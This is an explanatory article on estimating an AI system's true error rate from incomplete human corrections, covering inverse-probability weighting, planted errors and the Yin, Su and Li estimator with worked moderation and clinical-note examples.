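# Estimating an AI system's true error rate when human reviewers catch only some of its mistakes

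## Why does counting human corrections understate an AI system's error rate?

Many organisations have an AI system draft work and a person check it before anyone relies on it. For example, a doctor reads a visit note that software has drafted, or a moderator reviews a post that a classifier has removed. Over months, the record of reviewers' changes becomes a large body of evidence about the system, at almost no extra cost. But dividing the number of corrections by the number of outputs usually understates the error rate, because reviewers miss mistakes. An evaluator who knows how likely a reviewer is to catch a mistake can adjust for this by counting each correction as more than one error, a technique called inverse-probability weighting.

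Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. Reviewers check all 10,000 and fix 300 of the errors but miss the other 200. Counting corrections gives an error rate of 3%, when the true rate is 5%.

Such records build up routinely in clinical documentation, where ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note, rely on a clinician to edit and sign the draft. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 encounters from more than 50 specialties in the United States between 2023 and 2026. It estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that nothing in the software's input supported. For example, a clinician may add a laboratory result that the program never received. Such an edit does not show that the program mishandled its input, so the number of edits cannot be treated as the number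 of corrected errors.

Content moderation produces records on a larger scale. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, lets users contest a platform's decision to remove or restrict their posts. Users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That 30% is not the error rate for all moderation, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those whose posts are removed or restricted. A wrong removal is also counted only if the user complains and the platform then agrees, so the chance of counting it is the chance of a complaint multiplied by the chance that the platform upholds that complaint. On Reddit, moderators do the checking themselves. *The Gray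 Area* (2026), a study of five years of moderation logs from 24 of the site's forums, found that about one in seven cases was disputed and that humans frequently reversed automated removals.

### Notation and the basic result

The symbols below describe one output and its review.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| f | what the AI system produced | |
| Y* | the correct answer | |
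| Y | what stands after a person has reviewed the output | |
| Z | error indicator: 1 if f is wrong, 0 if it is right | 500 outputs have Z = 1 |
| D | correction indicator: 1 if the reviewer changed the output, otherwise 0 | 300 outputs have D = 1 |
| ε | error rate: the share of outputs that are wrong before review | 5% |
| q | detection probability: the chance that a reviewer who sees a wrong output notices and corrects it | 0.6 |
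| π | sampling probability, set by the evaluator: the chance that an output goes to a reviewer | 1 |

The correct answer Y* depends on a standard of correctness, and the choice of standard can change the error rate substantially. In *One note in three* (2026), an audit of 565 notes from three AI scribes, the share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. A figure for ε is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator defines what counts as an error. The argument below assumes a fixed standard.

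Assume that q is the same for every wrong output and that reviewers leave right outputs alone. When every output goes to a reviewer, an output can end up corrected in only one way: it must be wrong, and the reviewer must catch it. In symbols,

P(D = 1) = P(D = 1 | Z = 1) · P(Z = 1) + P(D = 1 | Z = 0) · P(Z = 0) = q · ε + 0 · (1 − ε) = qε.

The expected share of corrected outputs is thus 0.6 × 5% = 3%. This is lower than the true error rate by (1 − q)ε, or two percentage points. The count leaves out 40% of the errors whatever the true error rate is, because that proportion depends only on q.

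If reviewers see only a random fraction π of the outputs, the corrected share of all outputs falls further, to πqε. With π = 0.2, reviewers see 2,000 outputs containing about 100 errors, and they correct about 60.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, use the same model of review in a study of how to pay reviewers. In their simulations the AI system makes a prediction. If the prediction is wrong, a random draw with probability q(e), where e is the reviewer's effort, decides whether the reviewer replaces it with the right answer. In every other case the prediction stands. (They write p for the error rate, and their Z marks a correct final output, the reverse of the usage here.)

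In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) ask which uncertain cases a classifier should hand to a person, and they assume that the person is always right. This is equivalent to setting q = 1, which makes the correction rate among reviewed outputs equal to their error rate. The assumption makes it simpler to divide up the work, but it introduces error when someone uses the corrections to measure the system.

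Ecologists have the same problem when they survey animals, because a team that sees no frogs at a site may have missed frogs that were there. *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous* points out that a model without a detection step estimates the share of sites occupied multiplied by the probability of detection. The resulting map shows where observers are likely to find the species, which may differ from where it lives. A chart of corrections by department or document type has the same defect, since a tall bar may mean that the AI system errs often there or that reviewers read closely.

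### Why a missed error leaves no trace

After review, the example has 300 outputs with D = 1 and 9,700 with D = 0. Of those 9,700, 9,500 were correct and 200 contain errors that reviewers missed. The record doesn't distinguish the two groups, because in both a reviewer looked at the output and left it unchanged.

Even rereading the output would not reveal some kinds of error. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted legal drafting, distinguishes a fabricated citation, which a lawyer can look up, from a controlling precedent that the draft leaves out. Nothing in the draft points to the missing precedent, so a lawyer can find it only by redoing the research.

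Machine-learning researchers study this structure as positive-unlabelled learning, in which some positive cases are labelled and all other cases are unlabelled. Here, the positive cases are errors and the labels are corrections. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains that an unlabelled case may be a true negative or a positive that the labelling process did not pick. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) defines a labelling frequency, the chance that a positive case gets a label, which corresponds to q. It also sets the chance that a negative case gets a label to zero, which corresponds to the assumption that reviewers leave correct outputs alone.

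Ordinary missing data are easier to handle than missed errors because the analyst can see which values are missing. *Teaching Missing Data Methodology to Undergraduates Using a Group-Based Project* introduces weighting with an example of six people, two of whom have no recorded age. Students separate the complete records from the incomplete ones, then match each incomplete record to a complete one with the same sex and year of study, which stands in for it. Correction records can't be sorted this way because a missed error is recorded as D = 0, the same value as a correct output.

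The same number of corrections is therefore consistent with many different error rates. If reviewers catch every error (q = 1), an error rate ε of 3% gives an expected 300 corrections in 10,000 outputs. So does an error rate of 5% with q = 0.6, 10% with q = 0.3, or 30% with q = 0.1. More data of the same kind would not help distinguish these cases, because even a million outputs would give a very precise estimate of only the product qε and leave ε and q as uncertain as before.

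Random sampling alone does not correct the undercount, because reviewers can miss errors in the sample too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) considers audits in which people check some of a model's answers and their verdicts are true. Without further assumptions, the unchecked answers could be all right or all wrong, so the overall accuracy could lie anywhere between those extremes. Choosing the checked answers at random solves that problem because the audited accuracy then equals the true accuracy on average, but this depends on the verdicts being true. If the usual reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen outputs from the running example, the sample will contain about 50 errors, the reviewers will correct about 30, and the estimated error rate will again be about 3%.

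The record of corrections does provide a lower bound on the error rate. If every correction fixed a real error, at least 3% of the outputs were wrong. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, make this argument for appeals against content removals. Users who appeal are unrepresentative, so their results can't be projected to everyone else. The lower bound still holds, because wrongful removals that users don't appeal can only raise the true error rate above it. But the bound assumes that the platform reversed removals only because they were wrong, and a platform that restores posts out of goodwill will inflate it.

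People go wrong when they treat the number of corrected errors as an estimate of the total rather than a minimum. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examines Meta's published figures on adult nudity. In late 2024, the company's enforcement actions roughly doubled from the previous quarter, to 66.6 million, and successful appeals more than doubled. These figures don't show how often Meta removed innocent posts, because many people whose posts are wrongly blocked never appeal, and willingness to appeal varies between groups. Davy compares the gap to the "dark figure" of crime, the offences that nobody reports to the police. Criminologists estimate that figure by surveying victims. A platform can estimate its errors more easily, because it holds all the posts and can review a sample itself.

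### Three rates that people confuse

The example contains three percentages, and each answers a different question.

| Rate | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the AI system | ε | 5% |
| Correction rate | qε | 3% |
| Error rate after review | (1 − q)ε | 2% |

Reviewers either catch an error or miss it, so the AI system's error rate is the correction rate plus the error rate after review. If reviewers correct errors in 3% of outputs and miss errors in another 2%, the system's error rate is 5%. The 3% measures how much the reviewers change, and the 2% is the error rate in the finished work that patients or customers receive. The 5% matters to anyone comparing two models or deciding whether review is still necessary. If a manager mistakes the 3% for the system's error rate and abolishes review as a result, errors in the finished work will rise from 2% to 5%.

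This confusion can affect official reporting. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, observe that the law does not define accuracy, and that a platform could report the share of decisions that were not overturned on complaint. With the example's numbers, that platform would publish 1 − qε, or 97%, for a system that is right 95% of the time. It could also raise the figure by upholding fewer complaints.

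Changes over time are just as hard to read. Suppose the correction rate falls from 3% to 1.5%. Several histories fit.

| | ε | q | Correction rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 0.6 | 3% | 2% |
| The model improves | 2.5% | 0.6 | 1.5% | 1% |
| Reviewers pay less attention | 5% | 0.3 | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| The model gets worse and attention collapses | 7.5% | 0.2 | 1.5% | 6% |

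A dashboard of corrections would show the same decline in all of these cases, even though the errors that reach users halve in one and triple in another. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that platforms should look for the explanation behind a drop in reversals and never treat the drop itself as an improvement. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), on measuring how companies use AI agents, makes a related point about approvals. If a log records an output that a person examined and accepted the same way as one that nobody opened, the company cannot tell well-founded trust from rubber-stamping. Many production systems do not even link a person's later change to the AI output it replaced, so D itself is missing.

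The error rate ε and the share of errors that reviewers catch, q, may also move together. A reviewer who has seen few errors lately has less reason to look hard for the next one, so q can fall when the model improves. If ε falls from 5% to 4% and q from 0.6 to 0.4, the correction rate drops by nearly half, from 3% to 1.6%, although errors have fallen by only a fifth. The share of outputs that are still wrong after review rises from 2% to 2.4%.

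### How weighting repairs the count

An estimator is a rule for turning data into a guess at an unknown quantity. Its bias is the average of its guesses, over many repetitions of the sampling and review, minus the true value, and it is unbiased if this difference is zero. The raw correction rate is a biased estimator of ε because its average is qε.

Inverse-probability weighting counts each observed case as 1 divided by the chance of observing it. Survey statisticians have long used this method. If one household in five receives a questionnaire, each reply stands for five households. Similarly, if reviewers catch an error with probability q = 0.6, each corrected error stands for 1/0.6, or about 1.67, errors. The 300 corrections then represent 500 errors, including 200 that reviewers missed, and the estimated error rate is 5%.

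A small example can illustrate what unbiasedness means. A batch contains exactly two wrong outputs, and the reviewer catches each with probability 0.6, independently of the other.

| Errors caught | Probability | Raw count | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Average | | 1.2 | 2 |

The raw count averages 1.2, while the weighted count averages 0.48 × 1.67 + 0.36 × 3.33 = 2, the true number, although no single batch yields 2. Weighting removes the systematic undercount but leaves random variation between batches, which matters less as the number of errors grows.

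When only a sample of outputs goes to review, the chance of observing an error is πq, so each correction counts as 1/(πq) errors. The evaluator chooses π but has to measure q, for instance by planting known errors among the outputs or by having experts recheck a random sample. Any inaccuracy in q carries over to the estimated error rate. From the same 300 corrections, an evaluator who believes q is 0.8 will report an error rate of 3.75%, and one who believes it is 0.4 will report 7.5%.

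## How does the estimator recover the true figure?

Yin and colleagues designed their estimator to estimate the average true answer, but with a small change it can estimate the error rate instead. Suppose the AI system moderates 10,000 posts and gives each one a 1 if it judges that the post breaks the rules and a 0 if not. The average true answer is then the share of posts that really break the rules.

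As in the running example, 500 of the outputs are wrong. Suppose the system marks 800 posts as rule-breaking, including 150 that don't break the rules, and passes 350 posts that do. The true number of rule-breaking posts is 800 − 150 + 350 = 1,000, or 10%.

### Building the estimator in steps

The simplest estimate, 8%, is the average of the system's own outputs. It needs no human work, but it is off by the net effect of the system's mistakes.

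The evaluator now sends a random fifth of the posts to reviewers (π = 0.2). Those 2,000 posts contain about 70 violations that the system passed and 30 innocent posts that it marked. Reviewers catch 60% of each kind of error, so they mark 42 more posts and clear 18. The change to each post is Y − f, the final answer minus the AI output. It is +1 for a newly marked post, −1 for a cleared one and 0 for one left alone. The changes add up to 42 − 18 = 24.

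Adding the reviewers' 24 changes to 800 barely moves the estimate, because most posts never reached a reviewer. Each reviewed post represents five posts, so the evaluator multiplies the 24 changes by 1/π to get 120. This raises the total to 920, which is what the reviewers would have reached if they had checked every post. That total is still too low because reviewers miss 40% of the errors. Multiplying by 1/q as well turns 120 into 200 and gives the correct total of 1,000.

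| Step | Calculation | Estimated share of rule-breaking posts |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs alone | 800 | 8% |
| Add the reviewers' changes | 800 + 24 | 8.24% |
| Weight for partial review | 800 + 24/0.2 | 9.2% |
| Weight for missed errors | 800 + 24/(0.2 × 0.6) | 10% |

The same weights recover the number of errors. Reviewers changed 42 + 18 = 60 posts, and 60/(0.2 × 0.6) = 500.

The evaluator can sample some outputs with a higher probability than others. Suppose that 2,000 of the posts are in a difficult category and contain 300 of the errors, while the other 8,000 contain 200. The evaluator reviews half of the difficult posts and one in eight of the rest, or 1,000 from each group. Reviewers will correct about 90 errors in the difficult group and 15 in the other. The estimator divides each group's corrections by that group's sampling probability and the 0.6 catch rate, which gives 90/(0.5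 × 0.6) + 15/(0.125 × 0.6) = 300 + 200 = 500 errors. If the evaluator ignored the uneven sampling and divided all 105 corrections by 0.2 × 0.6, the estimate would be 875.

It is easy to use the wrong number for q. When reviewers check everything in the running example, 98% of the finished outputs are right, so a manager might well describe the reviewers as 98% accurate. Dividing by 0.98 instead of 0.6 gives about 306 errors, hardly more than the raw count of 300. Choi and colleagues warn of the same mistake with AI judges, which are models that grade another model's answers. A judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate whenever most of the answers are right. Similarly, a reviewer who approved all 10,000 posts unread would be right about 95% of them but would catch no errors, so q would be zero.

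### The formula of Yin, Su and Li

The full formula of Yin and colleagues has one more ingredient, planted errors. These are outputs that the evaluator makes wrong on purpose, knowing the right answer, to see whether the reviewer catches them. In their scheme reviewers earn a bonus for catching them, which gives people a reason to keep looking when the AI system is rarely wrong. The estimate of the average true answer is

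θ̂ = the average, over all n outputs, of f + (Y − f) · ξζ / [(1 − ρ)πq].

Here f, Y, π and q have the same meanings as before. The remaining symbols describe what happened to each output.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ̂ | the estimate of the average true answer |
| ξ | 1 if the output went to a reviewer, otherwise 0 |
| ζ | 1 if the reviewer saw the AI system's real output; 0 if the reviewer saw a planted error, or if nobody reviewed the output |
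| ρ | the share of reviewed items that the evaluator turns into planted errors |

Each output contributes f, the system's own answer. If the product ξζ is 1 rather than 0, the output also contributes the reviewer's change divided by (1 − ρ)πq. That divisor is the chance that an error in the output leads to a usable correction. The output must go to review (probability π), the evaluator must leave it unchanged (1 − ρ), and the reviewer must catch the error (q). Both π and q can vary with X, the features of the item. In the paper, q also depends on the reviewer's effort and is written q(e(X)).

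The evaluator has to leave planted items out of the correction because the AI system did not make those errors. Suppose ρ = 0.1, so that 200 of the 2,000 reviewed posts carry planted errors. The other 1,800 contain about 90 real errors. Reviewers catch 54 of these and about 120 of the planted ones. If the evaluator counted all 174 changes, the estimate would be 174/(0.2 × 0.6) = 1,450 errors, nearly three times the true number.

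The reviewed items that carry a planted error are chosen at random, so the rest are still a random sample of the system's outputs. Leaving out the planted items makes the sample 10% smaller, and the factor 1 − ρ = 0.9 corrects for that. The estimate becomes 54/(0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6) = 500.

A post with a planted error still counts in the average through its f, so the evaluator must keep the system's original output as well as the altered one. The evaluator can also plant items from outside the batch, such as old mistakes with known answers. If these are added to the sampled outputs and left out of the average, reviewers still check every real output in the sample, and the factor 1 − ρ disappears.

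Yin, Su and Li call the formula the "incentive-robust active estimator". The name and formula are the same in the first version of the paper, from March 2026, and in the June revision, which they presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The revision adds an extension in which the detection probability and the share of planted errors vary with the difficulty of the task, so each difficulty level has its own weight. One line in the paper's set-up mistakenly gives the chance of a wrong final answer as p(1 − e), using effort e where the rest of the argument requires q(e). The two are equal in the paper's simulations, which set q(e) = e, but not in general.

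### An error-rate version

A system's average output can be right even when many of its individual outputs are wrong. If the system had wrongly marked 250 innocent posts out of 10,000 and passed 250 that broke the rules, the two kinds of error would cancel, and its average would be exactly right despite an error rate of 5%. For many tasks, such as writing medical notes, the outputs cannot be averaged.

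An evaluator who wants the error rate needs the average of the error indicator Z in place of the average of Y*. The derivation follows the same steps as before. The starting guess is that every output is right, so Z = 0 throughout and the first term of the formula vanishes. A correction shows that the guess was wrong for that output and raises it from 0 to 1. The correction indicator D therefore takes the place of Y − f:

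ε̂ = the average, over all n outputs, of Dξζ / [(1 − ρ)πq].

This formula adapts the work of Yin, Su and Li, who prove their results for the average answer and for related quantities such as regression coefficients, but do not state an estimator of the error rate. For yes-or-no answers the change is slight, because D is the absolute value of Y − f, so a wrongly marked post and a wrongly passed one add up instead of cancelling.

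When there are no planted errors and π and q are the same for every output, the formula reduces to the number of corrections divided by nπq. This is how 60 corrections gave an estimate of 500 errors, or 5% of 10,000 outputs.

### Ten posts through both formulas

The table below applies both formulas to ten posts. The sampling probability π is 0.8, the evaluator plants an error in one in six reviewed items (ρ = 1/6), and q is 0.6. The divisor is therefore 5/6 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.4, and each usable correction counts 1/0.4 = 2.5 times.

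| Post | f | Y* | ξ | ζ | Y | D | Term for the average answer | Term for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
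| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | | | | | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The system is wrong about posts 2, 4, 5 and 8, so the true error rate is 40%. Reviewers corrected posts 2 and 4, but they missed the error in post 5 and were never shown post 8. The system had correctly passed post 6, but the evaluator planted an error by showing the reviewer a 1, which the reviewer changed back to 0. This counts as a change (D = 1), but it is excluded from both sums because ζ = 0.

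Three of the ten posts break the rules and the system marked three, but only post 7 is in both groups, so the system made four errors. The first formula correctly estimates that 30% of the posts break the rules, because the corrections to posts 2 and 4 cancel. In the second formula, the two corrections add up to 5 estimated errors, which gives an error rate of 50% when the true rate is 40%.

The gap between 50% and 40% is due to chance, as it was in the earlier batch of two errors. With four wrong outputs, a single estimate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, but the estimates average 40% over many repetitions.

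The estimate of the average answer can take impossible values. If the only usable corrections were to posts 4 and 5, which happens about 6% of the time, the first formula would give −20% as the share of rule-breaking posts. Such results become rare as the number of corrections grows.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula combines a guess for every item with a correction from a sample, a structure older than modern AI. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, applied it to the predictions of machine-learning systems. They considered a scientist with a large set of predictions, such as protein structures, and a small set of laboratory measurements. Treating the predictions as data may bias the answer, and using only the measurements wastes the predictions. Their estimator takes the average prediction over the large set and subtracts a "rectifier",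 the average amount by which predictions exceed the measured values in the small set. They note that survey statisticians already knew this as the difference estimator.

In the moderation example, experts who made no mistakes would find all 100 errors among 2,000 sampled posts. They would mark 70 more posts and clear 30, a net increase of 40, or 2% of the sample. Adding this to the system's 8% gives the correct 10%. With the ordinary reviewers' changes, the same method gives only 9.2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about how good the predictions are, but they treat the measurements as a gold standard.

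*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) changes how the analyst chooses the sample. The analyst requests human labels mostly for items where the model is unsure, instead of giving every item the same chance. For a yes-or-no question, uncertainty is twice the smaller of the two probabilities that the model assigns. An item the model calls 50–50 scores 1 and an item it calls 95–5 scores 0.1, so the first is ten times as likely to get a human label. To account for these unequal chances, each label is weighted by 1/π, where π is the item's chance of getting a label. The estimator is the average over all items of f + (Y − f)ξ/π, where f is the model's prediction, Y is the human label, and ξ is 1 if the item gets a label and 0 otherwise. When all items have the same chance, this is the same as the prediction-powered estimator.

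Zrnic and Candès describe their formula as essentially the augmented inverse-probability-weighted (AIPW) estimator, which statisticians developed for missing data. "Augmented" refers to the model's prediction, which supplies a value for every item before the weighted correction. A later paper, *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), notes that the prediction-powered estimator also closely resembles AIPW.

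The two earlier methods that this estimator builds on assume that every label collected is correct. Yin and colleagues write that the earlier active estimator is "only unbiased for labels that are completely accurate", and they correct for this by dividing by q. The correction doesn't depend on planted errors or bonuses. When they compared their method with active and uniform sampling, they simulated workers who catch 80% of errors and added the factor 1/q to those estimators too, so that they weren't comparing a corrected estimate with two biased ones. An organisation that plants no errors can apply the same correction by setting ρ to zero.

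In the older estimators, f can be any prediction, including a probability. With 1/q in the formula, f must be the exact output the reviewer saw, because the method relies on Y − f being zero whenever the reviewer changes nothing. Suppose the model gives a post a 0.9 probability of breaking the rules, the screen shows the reviewer a 1, and the reviewer rightly accepts it. If every post goes to review and the evaluator uses 0.9 as f, the older formula gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, which is correct. With q = 0.6, the newer one gives 0.9 + 0.1/0.6, or about 1.07, because it inflates the gap between 0.9 and 1, which has nothing to do with missed errors. Yin, Su and Li avoid this in their simulated review by turning each probability into a yes or no before the reviewer sees it.

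Dividing by a detection rate also has a precedent in medical testing, where a screening test misses some cases of a disease. Choi and colleagues use the standard correction, which they trace to Rogan and Gladen in 1978, for AI judges. If a judge accepts a share s of right answers and a share α of wrong ones, the true accuracy is the overall acceptance rate minus α, divided by s − α. The same formula works for human reviewers. Reviewers who never change a right output have s = 1, and reviewers who miss 40% of errors have α = 0.4, so the divisor is 1 − 0.4, which is the detection rate q. They leave 97% of the outputs in the running example unchanged, so the accuracy is (0.97 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 95%, and the error rate is again 5%. When π and q are constant and nobody makes false corrections, the error-rate version is this older correction applied to a random sample.

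Another remedy for unreliable labels does not require q. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, observe that existing methods "usually treat the audit labels as correct". In their method, experts label a random subset of the cases that ordinary reviewers have already labelled. A first correction uses the experts' labels to correct the reviewers' labels, and a second uses the corrected labels to correct the automated ones. The researcher sets both sampling probabilities, so every weight is known in advance. The formula of Yin, Su and Li does not require an expert for each new batch, but the evaluator has to know how often reviewers catch the system's mistakes.

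## What must hold for the estimate to be unbiased?

The examples so far assumed that reviewers never change a correct output and catch every kind of error equally often. Real reviewers may violate both assumptions, so an evaluator has to know which ones the result depends on. Yin and colleagues prove in an appendix that their estimator is unbiased, using each assumption at a particular step.

### The proof, line by line

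E[A] is the average of a quantity A over repetitions of the sampling and review, and E[A | X] is the same average among items with features X. The proof starts with the contribution of one output, f + (Y − f) · ξζ / [(1 − ρ)πq], and first averages over the evaluator's random draws. Among items with features X, the product ξζ is 1 with probability (1 − ρ)π(X) and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes these draws without regard to what the reviewer will do, so ξζ / [(1 − ρ)π(X)] can be replaced by its average, 1. The average contribution is therefore E[f] + E[(Y − f)/q(X)], where Y is the answer that stands if a reviewer checks the real output.

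The rest of the proof depends on one identity:

E[Y − f | X] = q(X) · E[Y* − f | X].

This condition means that the average change reviewers make is a fraction q of the average change they should make. In the moderation example, the system passed 9,200 posts, of which 350 broke the rules. Perfect reviewers who checked all of them would raise the average answer by 350/9,200, or 3.8 percentage points. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors mark 210 posts and raise the average by 2.3 points, which is 0.6 × 3.8.

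Yin and colleagues derive the identity in five lines. Below, m(X) is the average of Y* − f among the wrong outputs with features X.

1. E[Y − f | X] = E[D(Y* − f) | X]. If the reviewer changes nothing, Y equals f and both sides are zero. If the reviewer changes a wrong output, the new answer is the right one, so Y − f equals Y* − f.
2. This equals P(D = 1 | X) · m(X), the chance of a correction times the average size of an error, provided that the errors reviewers catch are on average as large as the errors they miss.
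3. This equals q(X) · P(Z = 1 | X) · m(X), because an output ends up corrected only if it is wrong and the reviewer catches the error.
4. This equals q(X) · E[Z(Y* − f) | X], because the chance of an error times its average size is the average error with right outputs counted as zero.
5. This equals q(X) · E[Y* − f | X], because right outputs have Y* = f and contribute zero with or without the factor Z.

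The paper's second line averages the gap between the true and the wrong answer without restricting the average to wrong outputs. A wrong answer exists only where the AI system made a mistake, so the line makes sense only with that restriction, which m(X) includes.

Dividing by q(X) and averaging over all items turns E[(Y − f)/q(X)] into E[Y*] − E[f]. Adding E[f] leaves E[Y*], the average true answer.

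The proof for the error rate is shorter. If reviewers leave correct outputs alone, E[D | X] = q(X) · P(Z = 1 | X) by the definition of q. Dividing by q(X) and averaging gives ε. The size of an error doesn't matter because every error counts as 1.

Neither proof requires that the chance of catching one error be independent of whether others are caught. A tired reviewer may miss ten errors in a row, which makes the estimate more variable but does not bias it as long as q is right on average.

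### The conditions

| Condition | Where the proof needs it | Does the error rate need it too? |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator knows π, π is above zero for every output, and selection for review depends only on X and chance | Removing the evaluator's draws | Yes |
| The evaluator knows q, and q is above zero for every kind of error | Dividing by q | Yes |
| Reviewers never change a right output | Line 1 | Yes |
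| f is the output that the reviewer saw | Line 1 | Yes |
| Every correction gives the right answer | Line 1 | No, if q counts every change to a wrong output |
| Among outputs with the same X, detection does not depend on which error the system made or how large it is | Line 2 | No, if q(X) is the average over the errors that occur |

The simulations of Yin and colleagues satisfy all of these conditions by construction, and their confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should. This confirms the algebra, but it is not evidence that real reviewers meet the conditions. Yin and colleagues also acknowledge in their conclusion that the paper assumes "homogeneous human agents with known effort-accuracy relationships".

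### Outputs that reach reviewers by another route

The evaluator can guarantee the condition on π by drawing the sample at random and recording the probabilities. The condition fails when outputs are chosen for review in some other way. Suppose the evaluator thinks reviewers see a random fifth of the 10,000 outputs, but the review queue puts outputs with user complaints first. The 2,000 reviewed outputs might then contain 160 errors instead of 100. Reviewers correct 96 of them, and the estimate is 96/(0.2 × 0.6) = 800 errors, or 8%, when the true rate is 5%. If the evaluator had recorded complaints in X and set known sampling probabilities for outputs with and without them, the weights would have removed this bias.

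Weighting cannot correct the estimate if some outputs have no chance of reaching a reviewer. Suppose 1,000 outputs are in a language that none of the reviewers reads, and these contain 100 of the 500 errors. Reviewers see everything else and correct 240 of the other 400 errors. Dividing by their 60% catch rate gives 240/0.6 = 400 errors, or 4%, which leaves out the 100 errors they could not see. Chew and Williams similarly warn that their two-stage method can fail if people chose cases by undocumented rules or if some groups had no chance of expert review. They also advise sending experts some of the cases on which two reviewers agree. Sending only the disagreements would save money, but then nobody could learn how often both reviewers are wrong together.

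The evaluator must also know q exactly, because a measurement that is only right on average still biases the estimate. Suppose q is 0.6, but the evaluator's measurement comes out at 0.5 half the time and 0.7 the other half. With an observed error rate of 3%, the estimates are 6% and about 4.3%, which average 5.1% instead of the true 5%. This slight upward bias comes from dividing by an uncertain number.

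### False corrections

Reviewers sometimes change outputs that were right. If they do this to 1% of the 9,500 right outputs in the running example, they make 95 false corrections on top of the 300 real ones. The weighted estimate is then 395/0.6, or about 658 errors, which gives an error rate of 6.6%. In general, if a is the chance that a reviewer changes a right output, the estimate averages

ε + a(1 − ε)/q.

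Dividing by q makes the problem worse because it inflates each false correction as if it also represented errors that reviewers had missed. The raw correction rate here is 3.95%, about one point below the true error rate, while the weighted estimate is 1.6 points above it. With these numbers, the weighted estimate is less accurate than the raw rate once reviewers change more than about 0.8% of correct outputs. At that threshold there are 75 false corrections, so the raw count is 375 and the weighted count is 625, both equally far from the true count of 500.

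False corrections also bias the estimate of the average answer. In the moderation example, most right outputs are innocent posts that the system passed, so most false corrections mark a post as rule-breaking. If reviewers see every post and wrongly change 1% of right outputs, they mark about 88 innocent posts as rule-breaking and clear about 6 violations. This raises the estimated share of rule-breaking posts from 10% to 11.4%.

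False corrections matter more as the AI system improves. If only 50 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, and reviewers correct 30 of them but also change about 100 right outputs, the estimate is about 2.2% when the true error rate is 0.5%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) analyse the same effect in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. At Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, a language model labels sampled posts as violating a policy or not. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong. Missed violations can lower the measured rate by at most the share that the model misses, but false flags can raise it to many times the true rate when that rate is small.

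Dobi and colleagues leave their published figures uncorrected until the false-flag rate reaches roughly a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, the false-flag rate of 1% is about a quarter of the measured 3.95%, well past that threshold. An evaluator who knows the false-flag rate a as well as the catch rate q can remove the bias with the Rogan–Gladen correction. But planted errors measure only q, so measuring a requires outputs that the evaluator knows to be right.

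If the evaluator counts every edit as D = 1, useful additions, such as a laboratory result that a doctor adds to a correct visit note, affect the estimate in the same way as false corrections. The evaluator therefore needs a rule for which edits count, and has to apply the same rule when measuring q.

### Wrong fixes and errors of different sizes

When outputs are numbers or text, a reviewer may notice an error but replace it with another wrong answer, which cannot happen with yes-or-no outputs. Suppose the outputs are invoice totals and each of the 500 wrong ones is €100 too low. The true average is then €5 higher than the average of the system's outputs. If reviewers find 300 of these errors but raise each total by only €80, the formula adds 300 × 80/0.6 = €40,000 in all, or €4 per invoice, so the estimate of the average is €1 too low.

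The estimated error rate is correct in this case, because reviewers still changed 300 wrong outputs. But D and q must count the same thing. Suppose 30 of the 300 changes replace one wrong answer with another. If an evaluator counts only successful fixes when measuring q, then q is 270/500 = 0.54. If the evaluator then counts all 300 changes in D, the estimate is 300/0.54, or about 556 errors (5.6%).

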